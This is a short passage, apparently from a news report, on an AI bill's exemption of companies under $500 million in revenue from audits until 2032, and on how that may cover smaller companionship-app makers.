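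Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit until 2032. This exemption addresses a startups' group's complaint that the bill would burden small companies disproportionately. It probably also covers many companies that make apps specifically for companionship, which are smaller than OpenAI or Meta and may have fewer reviewers and less money for safety.
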